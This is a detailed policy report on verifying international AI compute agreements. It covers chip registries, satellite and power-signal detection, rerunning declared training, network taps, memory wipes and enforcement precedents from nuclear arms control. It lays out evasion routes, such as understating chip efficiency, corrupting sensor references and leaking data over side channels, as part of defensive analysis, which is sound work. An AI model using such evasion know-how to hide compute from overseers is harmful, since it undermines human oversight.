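An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake of 1970. A chip version of the Additional Protocol would extend declarations to chip factories, memory purchases and large new power connections, and would let inspectors visit any building that could house a cluster. Inspectors would have to arrive quickly because chips, unlike nuclear material, leave no particles behind. Baker thinks it best to write flexible powers into the first agreement. After 1991, the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took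 years longer and fewer states accepted them.

### How often nuclear monitoring caught violations

Baker compares the public record of three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds no known major failure by the strongest system in each, although weaker systems failed repeatedly.

| System | Known record up to 2023 |
|---|---|
| IAEA inspection of declared sites | No known attempt to take a bomb's worth of material from an inspected site, but inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
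| IAEA inspection with the Additional Protocol | One known case of undeclared activity by a state pursuing a bomb, Iran, which inspectors detected |
| INF Treaty, START I and New START | One American accusation of a serious secret violation, against Russia over a banned missile |
| International network of test sensors | Detected all six North Korean nuclear tests |

This is encouraging, but the strongest systems have faced few tests. One detection in Iran can't establish a high success rate, and Baker notes that nobody outside a well-kept secret programme would know that inspectors had missed it. Baker doubts that many such programmes exist, because a state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige has a reason to reveal it. A state that trained a forbidden model might prefer to use it quietly, so it would be less reassuring if no secret AI programmes had come to light.

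The Russian missile also shows how much time nuclear monitors have had. The United States made its accusation about five years after development of the missile began, and Russia had deployed fewer than 100 five years later. Baker judges that American monitoring was probably good enough, because the delay did not give Russia a large advantage. A developer could finish a forbidden training run in a few months, so a five-year delay would make an AI agreement useless.

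### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to almost any site in another member state. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets but can't refuse the visit. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. These rights are stronger than those in the Additional Protocol. No member is known to have used them, even though governments have accused one another of keeping chemical weapons.

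A government that demands a challenge inspection publicly accuses another state. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, since a cheater can't be sure nobody will use it. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, the IAEA's own staff request access as part of their ordinary work, so a visit need not mean that one government is accusing another. An AI agreement would probably get more use out of inspections that its own agency could start, including some at sites chosen at random.

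### How much of the world's stock researchers can find

No agency with such powers exists for AI, but researchers have tested how much outsiders can find without them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing every new chip under control, and finding hidden existing chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute. If members track all new chips, they have to search for old ones only when the agreement begins, but a state that hides a stockpile then can use it later.

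Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which had counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

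Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so its figures are approximate. They may also be in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI usually uses, whereas a registry has to count actual chips. The figure for China is close to the total that the country made or bought legally, as implied by Epoch AI's work on smuggling. Smuggled chips are therefore probably listed under unknown owners or under companies that no longer have them.

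Epoch AI knew less about where the 20.2 million chips were than about who owned them. It had identified facilities that held only 15% of them, or about three million. The other 85% are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, and a government could ask Google or Microsoft where their chips are. Even so, 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

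### The limits of satellite detection

A large data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which is unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits into a shipping container.

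Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100-equivalents need, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. Investigators would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a government hiding a site would not allow.

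The 10-megawatt limit rests largely on a small test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise data centres. It found every data centre in the test above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore doesn't establish where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not say how many large sites the test included, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret. If there were 30, a program that misses almost one large site in ten could still have found them all.

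False alarms matter too. If a program recognised every data centre but also flagged 1% of other industrial buildings, inspectors in a country with 100,000 such buildings would have a thousand false leads. Scher and Thiergart add that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

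A site just small enough to escape satellites will also be able to hold more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 8,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 22,900 for every 10 megawatts. A hidden site with the same power supply could then hold nearly three times as much computing power as it could with the chips in Omaha today.

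### When a state hides a site on purpose

As far as anyone knows, the owners of the data centres in Clymer's test were not trying to hide them. A government that wanted to deceive inspectors could disguise a building or suppress some of the signals that reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The upper end of that range would be hard to achieve. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre several times larger uses as much power as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply such loads. They think it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried lines. Instruments that detect vibrations can help find underground construction, but someone has to place them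 near a site already under suspicion.

The number of missing chips also limits how many a state could be hiding. But that limit is about a million chips, ten times the size of the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, so it excludes little. Better accounts of who owns the remaining 4.5 million chips would reduce this uncertainty for sites of every size, including sizes that satellites can't detect.

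How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit members have set. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP within about a month, but would need years to break one of 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 could break the 10²⁷ limit in about ten months. Members could therefore rely on satellites for much of the enforcement of a high limit for now, provided that better algorithms don't make smaller runs just as dangerous. Enforcing a limit as low as the MIRI draft's would depend almost entirely on the chip registry and on people who know about hidden sites.

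### Tips from spies and insiders

Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began in Iran, North Korea and Syria. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers after the country's defeat. The IAEA's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four. Intelligence agencies can recruit spies, intercept messages and track purchases of specialised equipment, all of which could also help find a hidden data centre.

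Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. States have good reason to doubt a rival's accusations, especially if the rival won't reveal its sources. Inspectors can settle the matter in a way more governments will believe, but only if the agreement lets them visit the suspected site.

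*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as three separate layers of verification. Each needs little new technology, so states could use them while engineers are still developing ways to monitor the chips themselves. But their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

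The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that at least one will talk, by the same arithmetic as in the sampling example. If each of 100 insiders had an independent 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk would be 63%. With 20 insiders, it would be 18%. Assuming independence is generous, since a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to reach the inspectors and probably somewhere to live afterwards. Secret projects may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the work.

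## Checking how chips are used without exposing secrets

With a complete chip registry, inspectors would know where the chips are, but not whether they are running a permitted chatbot or training a forbidden model. Inspectors who could read everything on the chips would soon find out, but they would also see model weights, training methods and customers' data, which no government would hand to a rival. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem, because warhead designs are just as secret.

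### How nuclear inspectors avoided seeing secrets

The simplest way to protect secrets during an inspection is managed access, which means inspecting under agreed restrictions. When inspectors visit a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the owner may cover sensitive equipment, lock away papers and log off computers, and may let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of touring them all. This works when the secret is separate from the evidence, which isn't the case for a warhead. The radiation that shows a warhead is real also reveals how it is built if measured in detail.

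Engineers designed information barriers for inspecting warheads. These instruments take the full measurement but show only a yes or a no. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two of them. CIVET is a simple, inspectable computer that analyses the detector's readings with software both sides helped to write. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed version of the readings.

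The warhead's owner has reason to worry that such a device will leak the measurement, and the inspector has reason to worry that it will approve any object. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, writes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Some barriers also compare each warhead with a reference recorded from a genuine one. If the owner substitutes a fake when the inspectors record the reference, later fakes can pass too. Both problems also arise with AI chips, which are far more complicated than a radiation detector.

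### One declared training run, step by step

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company declares a run half that size on 10,000 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the run takes about two weeks.

During training, the company saves the code, the data in the order they were used, and a snapshot of the model every half hour, about 700 in all. It also records the type of chip, the software versions and how the chips divided the work, because anyone repeating the calculation will need these details. A full snapshot of a model with a trillion weights takes up more than ten terabytes, so the snapshots alone would fill over 7,000 terabytes.

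The company then commits to the record by putting each part through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The company sends the inspectors only the hashes. These reveal nothing about the model, but the company can no longer alter its record without being caught.

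The inspectors wait until this point to choose, at random, which half-hours to check. The company delivers those parts of the record to a secure facility, where computers hash them again to confirm that they are the originals. The facility loads the snapshot from the start of each half-hour, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next snapshot. The inspectors learn whether the two match.

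If the company had falsified a tenth of the record, about 30 checks would have a 95% chance of hitting a false part, and the facility would need about 4% of the computing used in the original run. If only 1% were false, it would take about 240 checks, or a third of the original computing, but falsifying that little could hide only 5 × 10²² operations, a two-hundredth of the cap. More frequent snapshots would reduce the computing needed for each check but require more storage.

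Rerunning an honestly reported computation doesn't always reproduce the original result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the answer. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts first. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that the same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or even on repeated runs on the same chip.

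One solution is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out a protocol that uses hashes to check that the data hasn't been altered and checks the calculation within a tolerance. It also splits the work into blocks that many machines can check at once. But a tolerance leaves a cheater room to hide information in the last digits. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding exactly, and has demonstrated this for answers from a model with 4 billion weights. When a model is answering users, the only relevant detail that changes from moment to moment is how many requests the chips process together, which can be logged as a single number.

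A match shows that the record is true, but the company could have used the same chips for work it didn't record. Inspectors therefore use a method called compute accounting, in which they add up the chip-hours in all the company's records and compare the total with what the site could have done. The company's best way to evade this check is to claim that its chips ran less efficiently than they did. Ten thousand H100s working at the assumed speed perform about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the company claimed that they ran a quarter slower, it could hide 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations every month, more than twice what the MIRI draft would ban in a single run. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how to estimate how efficiently a given job should run.

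### Building a facility that both sides accept

The secure facility would process a company's most valuable data while giving a rival government answers it can trust. Scher and Thiergart say shared infrastructure of this kind would be difficult to achieve. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluding that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computing but could within about five years of serious effort if they built one mutually verified data centre and installed special-purpose monitoring hardware in the others.

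Cankaya's design uses three small clusters instead of a chip that both sides trust. The clusters would sit inside the company's own data centre, cut off from every outside network. The company's side, the inspecting side and a third party would each trust one of them. All three would receive the same data and repeat the same work, and nothing would leave unless their answers agreed. Both sides would have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass strands, which an expert can examine under a microscope.

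Even this design leaks a little information, because a rigged cluster could disagree on purpose, and each disagreement would pass one bit to the outside. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its flaws.

### Security features on the chip

Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which isolates a program from the machine's owner and issues a signed statement of which code ran. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says this is probably good enough to begin verification. It adds that OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an approach that others could use at scale now. This is encouraging for a company dealing with a friendly regulator, but rival states would find it harder to trust the signed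 statement, which is only as reliable as the chip's secret key and the company that installed it. China, for example, would have to believe that Nvidia had not shared its keys with the US government.

The H100 also has counters that track how many operations it performs. Engineers designed them to find software faults, and the chip's own control software can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest option against a determined cheater. One proposal that would be harder to defeat spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which stops the chip working once a licensed allowance runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the chip in a tamper-proof case. It would be easier to protect,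 but a single successful attack on it would defeat the whole system.

The same study cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Watching the cables

A company that trains a forbidden model in secret still has to get the model, or its answers, out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a monitoring device, called a network tap, on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, over a fibre that the company can monitor to check that nothing else is sent.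 It also rewrites the parts of each message where the company could hide data, such as sequence numbers and exact timing. The inspectors can later demand the traffic behind any hash and rerun the computation that produced that traffic. If they checked 3,200 records at random, they would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreported one record in a thousand.

When the paper appeared in June 2026, the device existed only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Much of the technology is ordinary. Deutsche Börse already uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, and the recomputation pilot that Amodo Design is building also uses such taps. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs the separate test site and lets the attackers there decide how to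 test the equipment.

Network taps at the edge of a data centre don't stop a hidden training run, because the chips exchange their results inside it. Taps further in would capture more, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that they still miss any traffic that stays below their level, such as messages within a single rack. The inner cables also carry far more data, which makes them expensive to monitor.

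A cheater could also bypass the cables by sending data over radio or by modulating the power supply. Cankaya thinks defenders could hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, though not to zero. At one kilobit a second, leaking a two-terabyte file of model weights would take about 500 years, but leaking a page of text describing a new training method would take 20 seconds. The limit therefore makes secret use of a monitored cluster almost pointless, but it gives the company little protection if the inspectors' own machines are leaking its ideas.

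### Reading the power supply

Training an AI model and running it for users draw power in different patterns, and a sensor outside the chip can detect the difference without the operator's help. Two teams (Gargiulo and Kulp; Rahman and Tajdari) used labelled examples to build programs that recognised training 97% and 98% of the time. Detection rates fell, in one case to 43%, when someone disguised the training in ways the examples didn't cover.

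Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a program to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answered requests or trained a small model. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

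These are impressive results for a single chip running a model of 168 million weights. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at the observed rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by reacting only when many chips triggered alarms at once, as they would in a large training run. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise to beat it.

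The method's weak point, like that of the warhead instruments, is the reference. When Kimpson mixed 18 stretches of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. Inspectors would not have noticed the fault, even if they had tested the program with openly run training, because it raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught more than 99% of the open training. They would need to control the chips completely while recording the reference, or record it on their own chips and hope that the patterns carried over to the inspected ones.

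### Narrow links and empty memory

Some methods make large training runs impractical without inspectors having to examine the work or see any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry answers to users, which are short pieces of text, but are too slow for the enormous files that chips must exchange when training one model together. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need more than seven months to perform 10²⁴ operations. Dividing a data centre this way requires only small modifications to existing equipment.

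Compression could weaken limits on the speed of links between groups of chips. If each group could send 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 28 hours. Compressing the update a hundredfold would cut that to 17 minutes, and researchers who work on training across distant sites are trying to achieve this kind of compression. Slow links would also hinder permitted services that send a lot of data, such as video generation.

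Inspectors could make hidden training even harder by regularly overwriting the chips' memory, which would erase any training progress not yet sent outside the group. They would send the machine a short starting number and have it compute enough numbers from it to fill its memory. They would then ask for the contents of random locations, allowing about a millisecond for each reply. In the design that Amodo Design tested, a processor can do about 41,000 steps of calculation in that time, but recomputing a missing number takes at least 65,536. Prompt, correct replies therefore show that the numbers were in memory, leaving no room for anything else.

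Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on an H200 server. Scaling the results up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system gives an estimate of about 43 minutes to wipe the working memory, or about 24 hours if the tray's disks are included. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the tray's working time. The inspectors would have to wipe every connected device at once, since the operator could otherwise move data between them, and Amodo Design has yet to work out how to wipe the network switches.

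Chips that nobody needs are much easier to monitor, because inspectors can disconnect them, seal them and check that they draw no power. A halt on training would be simplest to verify if members shut down the chips they had used for it, but most of those chips also earn money by serving users.

### Mathematical proof instead of a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a secure facility. It lets a company show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a Llama model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens.

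Cankaya argues that even this speed could be enough, because inspectors need proofs for only a random sample of answers. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 a day, so a company with 200,000 chips could produce nearly 11,000 by setting aside 100 of them. If every proof succeeded, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers were false. That could still mean up to nearly 5 million false answers if the company handled 17 billion requests a day, but if all requests took equal work, 56 chips could produce that many. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long.

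The calculation assumes that each request is one pass of the length zkLLM tested, but many requests are now much longer. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so they prove a close approximation of the model's arithmetic. A survey of 25 proof systems, which Cankaya cites, predicts that special hardware will make them 10 to 100 times faster. Proofs of training are further from practical use. *OVIG* (2026), which checks training by comparing samples of the model's updates, still considers proofs too demanding for routine use on large models. A proof also covers only the work that a company declares, so inspectors would still need taps or sensors to find undeclared work.

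### Six layers and what they share

Baker and colleagues expect states to combine verification methods, because each method can fail. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. The third layer includes rerunning declared work, because sensors alone can't show what a program did. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Layer | Readiness | Cost | Main weakness |
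|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Confidential computing on sale, secure metering years away | Little chip area, but older chips may need replacing | Requires trust in the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps on sale, versions for rival states in development | Goal of under 1% of the hardware's price | Miss traffic that stays inside |
| Power sensors with reruns | Tested on single chips | Sensors, plus a secure cluster for reruns | The operator can corrupt the reference |
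| Whistleblower programmes | Could start now | Low | Depend on how loyal the staff are |
| Staff interviews | Could start now | Low | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already operating | Met by each state | Other states can't easily check the findings |

If a government obtained a chip's secret key and forged its statements, the taps could still record traffic that no declared work explained. The taps would miss a finished model that an employee carried out on a disk, but the power sensors might already have detected the training. If the government had corrupted the sensors' reference, some of its engineers would know.

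Layers of verification help more if they fail independently. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But the technical layers all depend on guarding the same building. If there were a 10% chance of someone getting past the guards and defeating every layer, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 12%. A fourth device in the same building would barely reduce that chance, but a whistleblower programme could reduce it more because it doesn't depend on the guards.

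Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programmes and organised attempts to break the layers. They also assume that a violation would use thousands of chips for several months. Their framework is much less useful against a run on a few hundred chips, which could still break a limit as low as the one in the MIRI draft.

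### The bill compared with nuclear safeguards

Baker's earlier study of nuclear verification concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that states had managed in nuclear arms control. This rests on two large assumptions, that states would develop secure, private and affordable ways to inspect how chips are used, and that they would set up an initial inspection system they could expand quickly. The conclusion applies to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips.

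The comparison looks favourable for staff, since Shavit's estimate of 232 chip inspectors is close to the number the IAEA employs, but not for equipment. Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 15 million H100-equivalents would cost about $470 billion. Spread over five years, 1% of that is nearly $1 billion a year, about six times what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. At 10%, the annual cost would be more than sixty times the IAEA's spending.

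States could reduce the cost of monitoring by covering only the largest sites. This cost would be small compared with what companies spend on chips, and companies could pay it as a condition of operating. But the IAEA's budget is a poor guide to the amount, because nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras, while chip inspectors would have to rerun computations.

### Whether harmless data stay harmless

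All these methods try to escape Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which the access that reassures one state exposes the other. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley doubts that they can escape it for long, because a rival with better AI could later extract secrets from routine compliance reports. Even records of chips out of service could show how reliable a country's computing is, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. Vaynman had already warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring technology may not make arms control easier if it also improves espionage.

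The objection is stronger against some channels than others. A daily yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a long run of yeses carries almost none. A stream of hashes is riskier, because if a tap sent one for every fixed amount of traffic, the inspecting state could count them and track the company's activity from hour to hour. Engineers could prevent this by sending hashes at a constant rate, with dummy hashes filling the gaps. Kimpson's probe took almost 200,000 readings a second, which might show far more than whether a chip was training, so the detector would have to sit in a sealed box at the site and send out only an alarm.

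Daley's remedy, called filterability, would make such precautions a condition of the agreement. Before a state accepted a monitoring channel, technical experts would specify what the channel could reveal besides compliance. They would test whether repeated questions or combining the results with other data could reveal more, and limit how long anyone could keep the results. The inspected state would receive auditable evidence of what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in this way for six small verification tasks, though not for a whole agreement. Filterability also can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

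Filtering helps least when the information needed to check compliance is itself the secret. If a state must announce every large training run in advance, its rival learns the schedule, and no engineering can hide it without defeating the purpose of the announcements. A cap reveals less, because a state only has to show that it stayed below the limit.

Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In the debate over a full nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects the same with AI. A state that fears spying will restrict access, the remaining uncertainty will give opponents of the agreement a reason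 to demand more access, and those demands will increase the fear of spying.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants experts from rival countries to test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. A group of scientists did this for the test ban, spending two decades developing the detection system later written into the 1996 treaty. AI is changing too fast for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, with each country running its own trials in parallel.

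## Responding to violations and ending the agreement

When a power sensor detects unexplained training, or a random check finds chips missing, the members of an agreement have reason to investigate but not yet to punish anyone. Normally the accused state can explain, inspectors visit, and a political body rules on whether the state broke the agreement. These steps protect innocent states, but they take time, and governments have often failed to make the final ruling.

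### From query to penalty

In the nuclear system, three bodies handle suspected violations. IAEA inspectors ask about discrepancies and request access. The agency's board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. If so, the board must report the state to the UN Security Council, although the board has wide discretion over when, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Only the Security Council can order penalties that bind every country, and doing so takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

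Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

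The deadlines are strict, but the council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. No single member can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An appeal to the UN Security Council wouldn't help, since both countries have a veto there too.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. After the inspectors found that it had under-declared its plutonium, the IAEA asked in early 1993 to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance, but the Security Council only urged it to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

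The United States considered bombing the main reactor site, then agreed in 1994 to supply fuel oil and help build two power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council within weeks. The Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and the sanctions did not stop the programme.

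### Iran

Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions after Iran ignored an order to halt some of its work, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

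The negotiators also kept vetoes from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a party's complaint of a serious violation went unresolved, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Neither Russia nor China could stop the sanctions from returning, because any other permanent member could veto that vote.

IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. The deal had an elaborate procedure for responding to Iranian violations, but no way to make the United States keep its own commitments.

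On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating since 2018. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The UN sanctions returned later that year, and a second war began in February 2026. The board put off reporting its finding to the Security Council three times before it voted 23 to 3 to do so on 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* and ABP Live. Russia and China voted against. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that both countries opposed adopting the agenda when the Security Council met on Iran in October.

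The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants but also ended inspections there. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that inspectors were due at a newly declared enrichment plant in Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Nobody can rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium, though none of this proves it has.

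### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one. American officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the violation by testing the missile first over long distances from a fixed launcher and then over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-distance tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft.

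Russia denied the charge and in turn accused the United States of violations. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, and its joint commission met twice on the dispute without settling it. Washington did not publicly name the missile until 2017, partly to protect its sources. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August.

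Iraq's violations before 1991 went undetected, but in these three cases other governments knew enough to make an accusation years before the agreement collapsed. Better sensors would probably have changed little. Those governments lacked a judge whom both sides accepted, or a penalty that the accused state feared more than it valued the weapon. The INF dispute is the closest precedent for a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, because neither side had a higher authority to appeal to.

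### Breakout time

American negotiators wanted the 2015 deal to slow any Iranian effort to build a bomb, but did not expect it to make a bomb impossible. Their target was for Iran to need at least a year, up from two or three months, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This period, called breakout time, depends on the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and how far it is already enriched. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons, which is why the deal capped enrichment at 3.67%.

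The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, which was longer than the other parties would need to respond to a violation. The deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site, and about 65 days for a complaint to bring back UN sanctions. That left about nine months to notice the violation and, if sanctions failed, to try something else.

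The same sum works for AI. Suppose that members need 30 days to notice a hidden training run, 5 for the accused state to explain, 1 to get inspectors in, and 14 for everything else, including the inspection, the council's debate and the shutdown. Fifty days would be extraordinarily fast by nuclear standards. At the useful speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the largest cluster that members could stop in time has about

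N = L / (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × T)

chips, where L is the limit in FLOP and T is the response time in days. If a state instead expels the inspectors from a declared data centre and seizes it, members know at once, so T falls to 20 days.

| Training limit | Largest hidden cluster stopped in 50 days | Largest seized cluster stopped in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 580 H100s | 1,450 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,800 H100s | 14,500 H100s |
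| 10²⁷ FLOP | 580,000 H100s | 1,450,000 H100s |

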